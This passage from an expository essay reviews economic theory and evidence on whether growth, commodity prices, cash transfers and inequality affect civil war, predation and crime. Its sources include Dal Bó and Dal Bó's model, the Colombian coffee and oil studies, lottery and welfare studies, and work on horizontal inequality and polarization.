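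The groups in the last row still have a reason to bargain. If the threatened group hands over 20 of its 50, the would-be attacker gets 1,070 from peace, compared with 1,066 from war. The group that pays keeps 1,030, compared with 984 if it is attacked. But the other side may take the 20 and attack anyway. Blattman and Miguel describe a similar commitment problem, in which a state that promises rebels a share of revenue while it is weak will be tempted to stop paying once its economy and army recover. Rebels also know less than the government about its finances, so when it says it has little money and offers them little, they may suspect that it is hiding some.

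Fear makes war during a slump more likely. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Mutual fear and civil war* (2008) models two groups that each weigh the income they would lose by fighting against the danger that the other will attack. Neither knows exactly how bad the slump looks to the other, so a group that would prefer peace may strike first, even in a slump that would not have led it to attack if it had felt safe.

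### Steady growth and sudden disruption

If the level of income cancels out, something else must explain why poor countries have so many civil wars. Weak states and exposure to slumps are two likely reasons. Miguel and colleagues found no robust link between rainfall and growth in the industrialized countries, Latin America or Asia. An economy with irrigation, factories and offices does not shrink whenever the rains fail, so development can make slumps less frequent even if it doesn't make each one less likely to lead to war.

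Rich countries also seem able to survive slumps that might start a war elsewhere. Greece lost about a quarter of its output after 2008 and had strikes and riots, but no civil war. The rainfall study found no such protection in the richer African countries, but even these were poor by European standards and usually had weak states. Wealth alone may not explain why Greece avoided war, since it also had elections, pensions and a working police force.

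Expectations of future growth could raise or lower the risk of war. Blattman and Miguel take the theory to imply that expected growth lowers the risk today, but in the example above that depends on whether the growth would survive a war. Suppose this year's output stays at 100 but everyone expects the future to be worth twice as much. If the winner would inherit all of that growth, as with an oilfield that will produce for whoever holds it, attacking is worth 2,132 and peace only 2,100. If war would prevent the growth, as in a clothing industry that would lose its foreign customers once fighting started, attacking is still worth 1,092, far less than peace.

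Steady growth that raises wages, pays for a competent state and depends on continued peace should therefore make civil war less likely. A sudden disruption could make it more likely, even if the country eventually became much richer. The risk would be greatest if a new technology put millions out of work for several years and was expected to bring an enormous income to whoever controlled the state afterwards.

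## Does it matter whether the new wealth goes to workers or to owners?

In Bruner and Oxoby's game, and in Fearon's argument about civil war, growth left predation unchanged because the rewards of work and theft rose together. In practice, one often rises faster. A new oilfield can double a district's income while employing a few hundred people, whereas a high coffee price raises the incomes of everyone who picks the crop.

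*Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) examines how predation depends on whether new wealth goes to workers or to owners. It uses a textbook model of a small trading economy, but adds stealing from everyone else as an occupation open to workers.

### The choice between work and theft

Theft in the model can mean anything from breaking into cars to serving in a guerrilla army that taxes villages. People move into whichever occupation pays more. As more people steal, they get in one another's way and each takes less, so people stop switching once both occupations pay the same.

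Let *L* be the number of people who could work and L_A the number who steal instead. *K* is the stock of capital, *w* is the wage, and *r* is what a unit of capital earns. Output is then worth *rK* + *w*(*L* − L_A), because all of it goes either to owners or to people with jobs. Thieves take a share *A* of that output. The share rises as L_A rises, but each extra thief adds less to it than the one before. Workers and owners alike lose the share *A* of what they earn. Theft and work pay the same when

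(*A* / L_A) × [*rK* + *w*(*L* − L_A)] = (1 − *A*) × *w*

The left side is the loot per thief and the right side is what a worker keeps. Multiply both sides by L_A, drop the term that then appears on both, and this remains:

*A*(L_A) = [*w* / (*rK* + *wL*)] × L_A

The fraction in square brackets compares one person's wage with the income the whole country would have if nobody stole. If *w* and *r* both double, the fraction stays the same, so the same number of people steal, and they take the same share of an output twice as large. If *r* rises and *w* does not, the fraction falls, because a thief now gives up less relative to what there is to take. More people steal until crowding makes working and stealing equally rewarding again.

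When *L* is 1, the fraction is the labour share, or strictly what the labour share would be if everyone worked. Suppose thieves take a share *A* = 0.1 × √L_A of output, where L_A is the proportion of people who steal. If 1 per cent of people steal, they take 1 per cent of output, and if 4 per cent steal, they take 2 per cent. The proportion of people who steal is then (0.1 / labour share)². The table shows different ways of making a country three times as rich, starting from an income that would be 100 without theft.

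| Situation | Total income | Total wages | Labour share | People who steal | Output stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Wages triple too | 300 | 180 | 0.6 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Wages rise by half | 300 | 90 | 0.3 | 11% | 3.3% |
| Wages stay the same | 300 | 60 | 0.2 | 25% | 5% |

When wages rise by half, every worker is better off, yet four times as many people steal. The exact figures depend on an invented formula for theft, but any formula with the same general shape would give changes in the same direction. For scale, Dal Bó and Dal Bó cite an estimate that criminals in the United States take property worth more than 5 per cent of national income each year.

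Dal Bó and Dal Bó show that the effect also has the same direction if a single armed group controls all the theft in a territory, or if the government responds by hiring more police. In the case with more police, the combined number of thieves and police must rise, but the number of thieves alone need not. The two groups are counted together because neither produces anything.

### Growth that lowers the labour share

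The model has two industries, a capital-intensive one (oil) and a labour-intensive one (coffee). When the price of oil rises, the oil industry expands and draws capital and workers away from coffee. Coffee farms release more workers per unit of capital than oil firms need, so wages fall. Better technology in the oil industry has the same effect, even if nobody designed it to replace workers.

Capital can't always move so easily between industries. An oil rig, for example, can't become a coffee farm. In a second version of the model, capital stays in its own industry, and an oil boom raises wages. Predation can still increase, because owners' income may rise faster than wages. If firms in both industries can replace workers with equipment equally easily, this happens whenever labour receives a smaller share of income in oil than in coffee.

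Dal Bó and Dal Bó also construct a case in which progress leaves everyone poorer. By their equations, a 5 per cent gain in productivity in the capital-intensive industry raises the number of workers who steal from 10 in every 100 to about 15, while total output rises by less than 1 per cent. A 10 per cent gain raises the number to 26, and output falls below its starting level because so many people have stopped producing. With still larger gains, even the owners of capital lose. The example shows that this outcome is possible but gives no reason to think it is common, because it assumes that additional thieves barely reduce what each thief can take, which makes theft respond far more sharply than in the table above.

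Violence can also change what a country produces. When farmhands leave to fight, coffee production falls more than oil production because it requires more labor. A country may therefore come to depend on oil because of its civil war, which is another reason to study changes in world prices instead of simple correlations between oil dependence and war.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia exports both coffee and oil, and had a long civil war between left-wing guerrillas, the government and right-wing paramilitaries. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, compared 978 Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005, using records of more than 21,000 violent events from newspapers and a network of Catholic priests. They tested whether violence in coffee-growing municipalities rose relative to other municipalities when the price of coffee fell, and did the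 same for oil.

Colombian workers pick coffee by hand, and the crop provided about 30 per cent of rural jobs in 1997. Colombia sold so much coffee that fighting there could have pushed up the world price. Dube and Vargas therefore used only the price movements they could trace to exports from Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. Colombia's share of the world oil market was too small for fighting there to affect the oil price.

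The price of coffee roughly halved between 1997 and 2003, mainly because Brazil and Vietnam had expanded production. (Dube and Vargas call this a 68 per cent fall, but 0.68 is the change in the logarithm of the price, and reading it as a percentage overstates the drop.) Dube and Vargas estimate that, because of the fall, the average coffee municipality had 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks, 22 per cent more clashes and 14 per cent more casualties than it would have had without coffee. That amounts to about 1,000 extra deaths over seven years. Wages and working hours also fell further in coffee municipalities than elsewhere, as we would expect if violence rose because lower pay made recruiting easier. Paramilitary groups reportedly paid regular salaries above the legal minimum wage, so they could compete with farms for workers.

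Dube and Vargas also checked whether ruined coffee farmers had switched to coca, the raw material of cocaine, and so attracted the drug gangs. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in coffee districts.

The price of oil nearly quadrupled between 1998 and 2005, which led to about 14 per cent more paramilitary attacks in Colombia's average oil municipality. Wages and hours there showed no clear change, but local governments received more oil royalties, and paramilitaries kidnapped more politicians and community leaders. Armed groups had several ways of getting oil money. In one municipality, paramilitaries forced officials to award public contracts to particular firms and then took 30 per cent of the money. Thieves also often drilled into the main pipeline to steal oil.

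The evidence on oil is weaker than the evidence on coffee. Only 39 of the municipalities produced oil in 1988, and higher oil prices had no statistically significant effect on guerrilla attacks, clashes or casualties. But the same contrast appeared in other exports. Violence fell when prices rose for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco, and it increased when prices rose for coal and gold.

The size of the coffee effect is uncertain too. In an earlier draft, *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2009), Dube and Vargas estimated that the same fall in price increased the four kinds of violence by only 4 to 8 per cent. For the final version they used rainfall and temperature to predict where coffee would grow, and the estimates became several times larger. Both versions compare districts, so fighters moving into coffee districts from elsewhere would raise the estimates even if the national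 total of violence had not changed.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's theory of temporary slumps could explain the coffee result equally well, but it fits the oil result less easily. Violence in the oil districts increased when there was more to take, even though workers there had not become poorer.

### What other natural experiments found

Evidence from one country cannot establish a general rule. For *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (2020), Blair, Christensen and Rudkin searched more than 3,300 records and found 46 natural experiments on commodity prices and armed conflict within countries. They could put the results of 37 of these on a common scale, which gave them 88 estimates.

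They combined these in two ways. The fixed-effects estimate is an average of the existing studies that gives more weight to the precise ones. The random-effects estimate assumes that the true effect differs from place to place and averages it over all such places, including unstudied ones. The table gives both in standard deviations, so −0.021 means that conflict falls by 0.021 standard deviations when the price rises by one standard deviation. The *p*-value is the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if prices had no effect.

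| Commodity | Estimates | Fixed effects | Random effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 88 | −0.001 (*p* = 0.62) | 0.004 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Farm goods | 45 | −0.021 (*p* < 0.001) | −0.009 (*p* = 0.165) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | 0.010 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.010 (*p* = 0.001) |
| Hand-mined minerals | 16 | 0.004 (*p* = 0.03) | 0.004 (*p* = 0.07) |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 (*p* = 0.90) | 0.003 (*p* = 0.40) |
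| Several types combined | 10 | 0.004 (*p* = 0.59) | 0.006 (*p* = 0.73) |

Higher commodity prices do not change the amount of conflict on average. They seem to reduce it where the commodity is a crop, but they increase it where the commodity is oil or a mineral mined by hand. This is evidence against any general claim that wealth brings peace or that it brings war.

The effects are tiny when measured in standard deviations, but because conflict is rare in most districts, they can still mean a large change in the number of attacks. Blair and colleagues apply their farm estimate to coffee districts in Peru and Colombia, where coffee prices rose by 190 per cent between 1993 and 1998. The estimate implies that attacks there fell by 55 per cent.

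The farm result is much weaker under random effects, the appropriate method for predicting what would happen in a new place. The estimates for farm goods vary so widely that, if the true effects are normally distributed, as the method assumes, a higher crop price would increase conflict in about two out of five places. The oil estimates do not vary this widely.

Some of the variation may come from treating all crops as labour-intensive. One study in the collection found that higher banana prices made conflict worse only where large plantations grew the fruit. Another found that higher wheat prices made conflict worse in Afghanistan, where its authors argue that wheat farming uses relatively little labour. These exceptions fit Dal Bó and Dal Bó's theory well, but Blair and colleagues turned to this explanation after seeing which estimates had the unexpected sign, and they acknowledge that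 researchers rarely measure how much labour a commodity uses.

The farm studies had also left doubt about full-scale civil wars, which kill at least 1,000 people in battle in a year. The economists Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman had found that price changes did not affect whether such wars began. Ciccone's 2025 study used their data on 118 low- and middle-income countries and found that higher farm prices do make new civil wars less likely. Ciccone traced the disagreement to how Bazzi and Blattman had averaged the prices of each country's exports.

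Bazzi and Blattman weighted each price by the commodity's recent share of a country's exports, so the weights changed over time. If a country shifts from coffee to cotton, the index changes even if neither price does. Approaching war may itself cause the shift, for example if farmers abandon a crop that takes years to mature. Ciccone kept the weights fixed, and the estimated effect generally more than doubled. In sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2007, a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices over three years lowered the yearly risk of a new civil war by about 1.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 2.6 per cent.

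Fixed weights better isolate the effect of prices, but most of Ciccone's *p*-values lie between 0.03 and 0.10. An index based only on each country's main farm export gives no significant effect over 1957 to 2007. Ciccone has therefore removed an exception to the farm result without making that result much more certain.

All these studies cover fairly poor places and fairly short periods. The countries in the meta-analysis are on average 40 per cent as wealthy as the world at large and two thirds more prone to conflict. Most of the estimates capture what happened around the time the price changed, so they would miss slow effects, such as a government that gradually stops taxing its citizens because it can fund itself from oil.

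### Wealth that is easy to seize

Mining is a problem for the labour-share explanation. Commercial mines use a lot of equipment and few workers, so higher mineral prices should increase fighting around them, as higher oil prices do around oilfields, but price rises appear to have no effect. Mining gold and diamonds by hand employs many people, so higher prices should reduce fighting, yet they increase it.

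Political scientists explain this by how lootable a commodity is, meaning how easily an armed group can profit from it. The most lootable goods are valuable for their weight, need little skill or machinery to produce, and are hard to guard. Diamonds in riverbeds meet all three conditions, because they fit in a pocket, anyone with a shovel can dig for them, and they are spread over a wide area. A rebel group that captured a commercial mine would need engineers and a way to ship or refine tons of ore. Blair and colleagues are rightly cautious about this contrast, because they have only four estimates for commercial mines.

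Oil is a good case for separating the effect of loot from the effect of wages, because some countries have most of their oil on land and others have it under the sea. Oil is easy to steal from a pipeline, but rebels can't easily reach offshore wells, which are no more labour-intensive than onshore ones. Ciccone cites a study of 132 countries in which higher oil prices escalated conflict where the oil was onshore and reduced it where the oil was offshore. If oil led to violence only because it employs few people, the location of the wells should not have mattered so much.

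Crops can also be looted. Ubilava, Hastings and Atalay (2022), in *Agricultural Windfalls and the Seasonality of Political Violence in Africa*, found that when the price of a region's main cereal rises, militia violence there jumps at harvest time. The timing suggests that militias are after the crop, which is worth stealing once it has been harvested. A yearly average could hide the harvest-time increase if better farm wages reduced violence during the rest of the year.

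Governments and diamond traders use a certification scheme, the Kimberley Process, to try to keep rebels' diamonds off the world market. Dal Bó and Dal Bó argue that legal diamonds may cause conflict too, if mining them adds more to the wealth that people can steal than to wages. The results for commercial mines are evidence against this argument where the mines are well guarded.

Suppose that, in the worked example, the labour share has fallen to 0.3 and better locks and policing then halve what any given number of thieves can take. The proportion of people who steal drops from 11 per cent back to 2.8 per cent, as it would if the labour share had doubled, and thieves take only 0.8 per cent of output. The example leaves out the cost of the locks and policing, so it overstates the benefit, but it shows that wealth can go mostly to owners without more predation if it is hard enough to seize.

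### Wage subsidies and equal payments

A government might try to offset a falling labour share by taxing owners and giving the money to everyone else. In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, the effect on predation depends on who receives the money. If thieves and workers get the same lump sum, the gap between the rewards of theft and work doesn't change, so nobody stops stealing.

A wage subsidy goes only to people with jobs. With a labour share of 0.3, a subsidy that doubles take-home wages would reduce the proportion of people who steal from 11 per cent to 2.8 per cent, and would cost about 42 per cent of the income from capital. If the government divided the same sum equally among everyone, the country would be much more equal, but 11 per cent would still steal. In this model, predation depends on how much a potential thief could earn by working, not on inequality as such.

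Dal Bó and Dal Bó find cases in which a subsidy reduces theft so much that owners gain more than they pay in tax. But in the worked example, owners would give up 42 per cent of their income to reduce their losses from theft from 3.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent, so they would need some other reason to agree to the subsidy.

The result on lump sums is less secure than it looks from the algebra. People in the model compare only incomes, but hungry people may steal things that they would leave alone if they had eaten. A government can also stop paying people it convicts of theft. The payment then discourages theft in the same way a wage does, because it is income that people lose by stealing. Trials of cash payments are a better guide to how people behave than this part of the model. Wage subsidies only reach people who earn wages, and under some forecasts of AI, few people will.

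### If machines do the stealing

Dal Bó and Dal Bó prove that growth in the capital-intensive industry increases predation only if predation uses more labour, relative to capital, than the economy as a whole does. That is a safe assumption for burglars and for guerrillas with rifles, but it may fail for armed drones or for AI systems that break into bank accounts.

Dal Bó and Dal Bó do not discuss AI, so what follows is an inference from their equations. Suppose that predators use machines and no people at all. The cost of sending a machine to steal is then the income it could have earned in honest production. If K_A is the amount of capital that predators use, the condition for theft and production to pay the same becomes

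*A*(K_A) = [*r* / (*rK* + *wL*)] × K_A

The return to capital now replaces the wage, which reverses the effect of the labour share. If the labour share falls from 0.6 to 0.3, capital's share rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Under the same formula for theft as before, with *K* set to 1, the proportion of machines that predators use then falls from 6.3 per cent to 2 per cent, and the share of output they steal falls from 2.5 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Machines would be too profitable in honest work for most owners to use them for theft.

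This is reassuring only if machines do not also become better at stealing. If the technology that raised the return to capital also doubled how much a given number of machines could steal, predators would use 8.2 per cent of all machines and steal 5.7 per cent of output, more than in any row of the first table. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI improves production faster than it improves attack relative to defence. The evidence from coffee and oil has no bearing on that question.

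The reversed model also assumes that owners can freely switch their machines between production and theft and will choose whichever pays more. A government that already keeps armed drones for defence would give up little by also using them to extort money from its citizens. Higher wages would not restrain it, since it would no longer need to hire people to do the extorting.

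## Do poverty and inequality cause crime and revolt?

Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model predicts that an equal payment to everyone would not reduce theft, because thieves and workers would both receive it. Lotteries, welfare offices and a casino have given people money, or stopped giving it, in ways that let researchers check how people actually react.

Courts convict poor people far more often than rich ones. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) reports that American men in the poorest tenth by income are 60 times as likely as men in the richest tenth to receive a prison sentence within five years. In Sweden, which has less inequality and a generous welfare state, men in the poorest tenth are 20 times as likely. Poverty may lead people into crime, but a criminal record also makes it hard to find work, and a drug habit can cause both crime and poverty.

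### Winning money

Cesarini and colleagues matched lottery players to criminal records. In Sweden, they followed about 280,000 people and compared only players who had the same chance of winning each prize, for example because they held the same number of tickets, so only luck determined who won more. American tax records do not show how many tickets people bought, so in the United States they compared people who won big and small prizes from 2011 to 2014. They then subtracted any difference in crime between people who would win big and small prizes eight years later.

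About 3.8 per cent of the Swedish players were convicted of a crime within seven years. A prize of $100,000 raised that figure by 0.19 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the 95 per cent confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 0.11 points. Neither violent crime nor crime for gain changed by a statistically significant amount. In the United States, about 1.2 per cent of winners went to prison within seven years. The same prize raised that figure by 0.04 points, and the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 0.07 points.

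Cesarini and colleagues treated each prize as income spread over twenty years, so that $100,000 becomes about $6,000 a year, to compare these results with the gap in convictions between rich and poor. Swedes with 10 per cent more income than others have a conviction rate 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points lower, but a prize that raises income by 10 per cent lowers the rate by at most 0.08 points.

Most of the Swedish players were at least 50, an age by which most offenders have stopped, but the result was much the same for younger players, men and people on low incomes. Winning seemed to increase crime among the poorest tenth of Swedish players, although one such result among so many comparisons may be due to chance. The evidence on winners' children is weaker. It makes a large benefit unlikely in the United States, but the Swedish estimate is too imprecise to show whether a parent's prize makes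 children less likely to commit crimes.

### Losing a basic income

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a US programme that pays cash to poor people with disabilities. Until 1996, nearly all children on SSI kept their payments when they became adults. A welfare reform law then required officials to review every recipient who turned 18 after 22 August 1996, under a stricter test. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith, in *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, compared young people whose 18th birthdays fell within ten months either side of that date. Those who turned 18 after it were 36 percentage points more likely to lose their payments, which were worth nearly $10,000 a year to an adult with no earnings.

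Over the next two decades, losing SSI raised the average number of criminal charges per person from 2.04 to 2.50. Charges for crimes that bring in money, such as theft, burglary, fraud and prostitution, rose by 60 per cent. Other charges rose only slightly. The chance of being in prison in a given year rose from 4.7 to 7.6 per cent. Some people found jobs instead, but losing SSI raised the share of people charged with a money-making crime by twice as much as it raised the share earning at least $15,000 a year.

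Each removal saved the government about $49,000 in benefits, health care and extra tax revenue, but cost it about $41,000 in policing, courts and prisons. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith estimate the harm to victims at a further $85,600 per removal.

Cesarini and colleagues converted both sets of results to a common scale, the change in crime when income rises by 1 per cent. The conversion is rough because the studies cover different people and periods.

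| Evidence | Outcome | Change in risk when income rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing richer and poorer Swedes | Any conviction | −0.87% |
| Swedish lottery prizes | Any conviction | +0.38% (lower limit −0.20%) |
| Comparing richer and poorer Americans | Prison | −0.89% |
| American lottery prizes | Prison | +0.23% (lower limit −0.38%) |
| SSI at age 18 | Any charge | −0.47% |
| SSI at age 18 | Prison | −1.30% |

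The results may differ partly because the young people in the SSI study needed the money more. They earned less than $5,000 a year on average, so losing the payments could leave them unable to buy food or pay rent. A $100,000 lottery prize adds about $6,000 a year to a Swedish household that typically already has around $34,000. Cesarini and colleagues doubt this explanation, because they found no sign that prizes reduced crime even among the poorest winners.

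They think the conditions attached to the money matter more. A lottery winner who goes to prison keeps the prize, but SSI stops during a prison term and ends if the term lasts more than a year. The payments therefore discourage crime in the way a wage does. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith think this deterrent played a minor part. If fear of losing SSI had restrained people, they argue, removing them from the program should have increased every crime that leads to prison, yet they found no clear increase in violence other than robbery. This test is weaker than it looks, because fear of losing benefits might deter someone planning a burglary but probably not someone who throws a punch in a quarrel.

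Current need and current conditions cannot fully explain why the effect of losing SSI lasted so long. By 2007–2012, many people in the comparison group had lost SSI too, so the gap in the proportion receiving it had shrunk from 45 percentage points to 14. Meanwhile, the gap in the proportion facing charges for money-making crimes had grown from 3.6 points to 5.7. The recession after 2007 explains part of this increase. But almost nobody who turned to crime soon after losing SSI later moved into steady work, perhaps because employers would not hire people with a record. If losing a wage at 18 has a similar effect, compensating displaced workers ten years late will not undo the harm.

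### Cash for whole communities

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina in 1996 and began to pay every member a share of the profits, averaging at least $5,000 a year. Children's shares went into a trust until they left school, so the change in their daily lives came from their parents' money. Researchers had already been following 1,420 children in the area since 1993.

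The economist Randall Akee and colleagues used this study to estimate the effect on juvenile crime. According to Cesarini and colleagues, an extra $4,000 a year for four years reduced by 17.9 percentage points the share of children who had committed a minor crime by age 21. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from almost nothing to about 35 points, and there was no clear change in more serious crime.

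*Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with the same people at ages 25 and 30. Those whose families had received the money scored 43 per cent lower on a scale of risky or illegal behaviour, after adjustment for differences that existed before the casino opened. They also had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression.

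Everyone who received the money was American Indian and no one in the comparison group was, so anything else that improved for the tribe will look like an effect of the cash. Copeland and colleagues acknowledge that the tribe's investment in health care, education and housing might explain some of the benefit. Outcomes were better where families had received more money for longer, but that calculation includes the non-Indian children as having received nothing, so it partly repeats the original comparison. According to *Annual Research Review*, a survey of American cash programmes, psychiatric symptoms fell among children whose families the payments lifted out of poverty but stayed high among those whose families remained poor. This gives some support to the idea that need matters.

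Alaska comes closer to a basic income, because it pays almost every resident an annual dividend from the state's oil fund, whether or not they work. *Universal Cash and Crime* (Watson, Reimer and Guettabi, 2019) used daily police reports from Anchorage to measure what happened after the payment. Incidents involving drink or drugs rose by 14 per cent the next day and by 10 per cent over the following four weeks, while property crime fell by 8 per cent. Violence did not change. Another version of the paper reports a 17 per cent rise in drink and drug incidents and a 12 per cent fall in property crime over two weeks. Over a whole year the changes were small.

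Everyone gets the dividend, so the fall in property crime contradicts the prediction that equal payments leave theft unchanged, at least in the first few weeks after payment. The drop suggests that some people steal because they have run out of money, not because theft pays better than work. But a study of the weeks around payday cannot show how much crime Alaska would have without the dividend.

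Cash had its most striking effect when combined with therapy. In Monrovia, Liberia, Christopher Blattman, Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan recruited 999 men who lived partly by theft and drug dealing. They randomly assigned the men to be offered cognitive behavioural therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. The therapy lasted eight weeks and taught self-control and planning. Therapy or cash alone reduced crime and violence at first, but the effect faded within a year. The effect lasted among men offered therapy and then cash. Ten years later, they were still taking part in about half as much theft and drug dealing as men offered neither.

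The grant raised earnings for only a few months, so extra income cannot explain a decade of better behaviour. Blattman and colleagues suggest that running a small business for a while gave the men a chance to practise what they had learned. The study is good evidence that money can help someone leave crime, but also that $200 is not enough by itself.

### Theft and violence have different causes

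Ludwig and Schnepel (2024), in *Does Nothing Stop a Bullet Like a Job?*, reviewed American studies of jobs and welfare payments and concluded that both tend to reduce property crime but have little systematic effect on violence. In states that pay all welfare benefits at the start of the month, for example, property crime rises towards the end of the month as people run short of money, but violent crime does not. Since more than 80 per cent of American crimes are property crimes, a programme can reduce total crime a good deal without reducing violence.

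Recessions show the same contrast between property crime and violence. In the business cycles since 1933, burglary and robbery generally increased when the economy shrank, while murder followed no consistent pattern. If anything, murder fell in states whose economies did worse than others. Ludwig and Schnepel's leading explanation is that people with less money drink less and spend fewer evenings out, so they get into fewer fights. Drinking increased in Anchorage after the dividend, which fits this explanation, but violence did not.

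The reason may be that few murders are committed for money. In twenty years of FBI records, only 23 per cent of American murders served a practical purpose, such as robbery or control of a drug market. The rest arose mainly from anger, often in an argument between people who knew each other. Higher wages give people more to lose by killing someone, but this deters them only if they think about it at the time.

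There are exceptions. Summer jobs for teenagers cut violent crime by up to half in some American cities, although the teenagers who gained most financially were not the ones whose violence fell most. Violence also rose when poor people with a history of mental illness lost their health insurance. In Chicago, emergency money for people about to lose their homes roughly halved arrests for violence, but Cesarini and colleagues add that it increased arrests for property crime. The help probably worked by treating an illness, teaching a habit or keeping someone away from danger, which a general rise in income would not necessarily do.

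Failing to detect an effect on murder is also weak evidence that there is none, because murders are rare and a moderate effect is easy to miss. During the 1930s, cities that received more New Deal relief money had less property crime but no measurable fall in homicide. But Ludwig and Schnepel note in a footnote that the two estimates were similar in proportional terms, and that the one for murder was less precise. They also say that much larger changes in income could have different effects. Their only suggestive evidence about great wealth is that NFL players, who earn millions, have fewer arrests for property crime than other people but no fewer for violence. Since the league selects for aggression, that tells us little about everyone else.

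### When goods become cheap

People can also become wealthier through lower prices. If a new television costs little, a stolen one is worth very little, so burglars have less reason to steal televisions.

The economists Mirko Draca, Theodore Koutmeridis and Stephen Machin tested this with London police records from 2002 to 2012, which list what thieves took in each incident. Thieves took more of an item when its price rose and less when it fell. The clearest evidence came from metal, jewellery and fuel, because theft in London has almost no effect on the world prices of copper, gold and oil. Thieves in London took more metal when its world price rose.

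Falling prices for manufactured goods should therefore reduce the motive for stealing them. Their effect on total theft is less certain, because a burglar who leaves the television may take the jewellery instead. A comparison between goods can't distinguish this switch from a real fall in theft. Draca and colleagues did conclude that changes in the value of loot help to explain recent crime trends. But even if most goods became very cheap, thieves could turn to whatever remained scarce, including metals, land titles and money in bank accounts.

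### Does inequality lead to murder?

Latin America is richer than South Asia but has far more murders. It is also more unequal, and many researchers think inequality explains the violence better than poverty does. They usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it.

The economists Pablo Fajnzylber, Daniel Lederman and Norman Loayza compared homicide in 39 countries between 1965 and 1995, and robbery in 37. More unequal countries had more of both, and violence also tended to rise when a country became more unequal. They concluded that inequality causes violent crime. Their statistical controls make this more credible than a raw correlation, but unequal countries often also have corrupt police and large drug trades, which are hard to measure.

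The criminologist William Pridemore pointed out that such studies seldom controlled for poverty. Average income is a poor measure of poverty, because a country with a respectable average can still have millions of destitute people. When Pridemore repeated earlier analyses using infant mortality as a proxy for poverty, countries with higher infant mortality had more homicide, and the link between inequality and homicide largely disappeared. His objection is strong, but infant mortality depends on how a country distributes its doctors and clean water as well as on how poor it is, so controlling for it may remove part of the effect of inequality.

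Evidence from within one country avoids some of these difficulties. Ted Enamorado and colleagues studied more than 2,000 Mexican municipalities over twenty years and tried to isolate changes in inequality that violence had not caused. Between 2006 and 2010, during the government's war with the drug gangs, a one-point rise in the Gini coefficient increased drug-related killings by more than a third. They found no significant effect before 2005. They suggest that the spread of gangs had made it easier to become a criminal, so people at the bottom of an unequal town could now act on their incentive to do so. If this is right, inequality affects how many people join in organized violence once it is under way. Inequality cannot explain why the drug war began, since it had been falling in Mexico as a whole for years.

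The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson proposed a different reason why inequality might matter. Men kill other men mostly in disputes over respect, and Daly and Wilson argued that these disputes are competition for status. Where a few men have most of the wealth and the rest have poor prospects, a young man has more to gain from a reputation for toughness and less to lose by risking his life for it. This would explain why so many murders start with an insult and why the killers are so often young, single and unemployed. It also implies that growth would not reduce murder if it left men's ranking unchanged, because status depends on how a man compares with others.

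Daly and Wilson found some support for the theory in Canada. In most of the world, more unequal places are also poorer, but among Canadian provinces the richer ones tended to be more unequal, and homicide rates were linked to inequality rather than to low income. But there are only ten provinces, and they differ in many other ways. Changes over time fit the theory badly. Income inequality in the United States has grown since the early 1990s, while the murder rate has fallen by more than half. Status probably explains many individual killings, but men compete for it with neighbours and acquaintances, and a national Gini coefficient is a poor measure of how those men compare with one another.

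### Why revolt depends on groups

Rebellion requires people to act together. A poor farmer may resent a rich landlord but is unlikely to start a war unless thousands of others share the grievance and can organize. This may be why Fearon and Laitin, and Collier and Hoeffler, found that the Gini coefficient did not help predict civil wars.

The economist Frances Stewart argued that earlier researchers had looked at the wrong kind of inequality, and that what matters is "horizontal" inequality, or inequality between groups with a shared identity, such as religions, regions or ethnic groups. Suppose half of a country's people earn 10 and half earn 30. The Gini coefficient is the same whether rich and poor live side by side in every region or all the poor live in the north. But in the second case northerners have a common complaint and already share the churches, languages and local leaders that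 a rebellion can use.

Lars-Erik Cederman, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Halvard Buhaug tested the idea by studying ethnic groups instead of whole countries. Cederman, Gleditsch and Nils Weidmann combined maps of where each group lives with estimates of local economic output. Groups much poorer or much richer than the national average were more likely to fight the government. Slovenes and Croats, for example, lived in Yugoslavia's richest republics and were among the first to secede. Cederman and colleagues also found that groups shut out of national government rebelled more often, especially if they had recently lost power.

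This weakens the claim that grievances are too common to matter, because some grievances are rarer than others and are held by better-organized groups. It is compatible with Fearon and Laitin's finding that diversity does not by itself make civil war more likely, since a country can have many ethnic groups without excluding any of them. The main doubt is about the direction of cause and effect, since governments may exclude a group because they already expect it to rebel, and long conflicts make the regions where they take place poorer.

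Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray developed a measure of polarization to capture how far a society has split into large, distant blocs. In one version, for groups with population shares *p* and incomes *y*, it adds up this quantity over every pair of groups *i* and *j*:

*p*ᵢ² × *p*ⱼ × |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|

Without the square, this would be the sum used to calculate the Gini coefficient. The square gives extra weight to large groups, on the assumption that people feel more hostile to outsiders when they can identify with many others like themselves.

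Inequality and polarization can move in opposite directions. Suppose six equal-sized groups have incomes of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and incomes then converge within each half, so that three groups earn 2 each and the other three earn 5. Average income is unchanged, and the Gini coefficient falls from 28 to 21. But people now belong to two equal blocs, and Esteban and Ray's measure of polarization more than doubles, from 0.32 to 0.75, which by their account makes conflict more likely.

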